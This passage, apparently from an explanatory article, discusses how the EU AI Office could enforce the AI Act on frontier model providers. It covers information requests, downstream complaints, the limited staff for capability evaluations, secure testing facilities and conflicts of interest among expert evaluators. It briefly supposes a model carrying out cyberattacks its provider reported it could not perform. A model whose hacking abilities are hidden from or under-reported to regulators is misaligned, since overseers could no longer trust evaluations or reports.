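In October, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the recipients of the requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She saw a clear danger that firms under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Two days later, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The requests did not mean that any company had broken the law, and the Commission had not announced a fine.

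According to Mondaq, evidence can also come from outside the AI Office, because companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint if they believe its provider has infringed the Act. Such a company might notice that the model carries out attacks that the provider had reported were beyond its abilities. The complaint could give the AI Office grounds for a request under Article 91, though it wouldn't prove negligence.

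### Who would do the work?

In 2026, 40 of the AI Office's roughly 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission.

Forty people could repeat a few evaluations each year. At 220 days each, they have 8,800 working days in total. A team of four that spends 20 business days on one test uses 80 of those days, so ten tests would take about 9% of the total. This estimate is optimistic because the same staff must also read Model Reports, review replies to requests, write guidance and prepare for court. Only some of them will be able to bring out a model's full hacking ability, and the companies also want to hire those people.

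The Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission gave no details of the plans. With its own facilities, it would depend less on the providers' account of their tests, provided it also has people who can use the facilities well.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission bring in outside help by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, choosing experts through an open call or hiring contractors through public procurement. It may keep a standing list of experts so that it doesn't need a new selection procedure for every case.

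The Commission will have difficulty finding independent experts. When it appoints one, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider under investigation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for the companies that build them. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but the provider can object to an appointment, and probably will if it faces a fine of €600 million.
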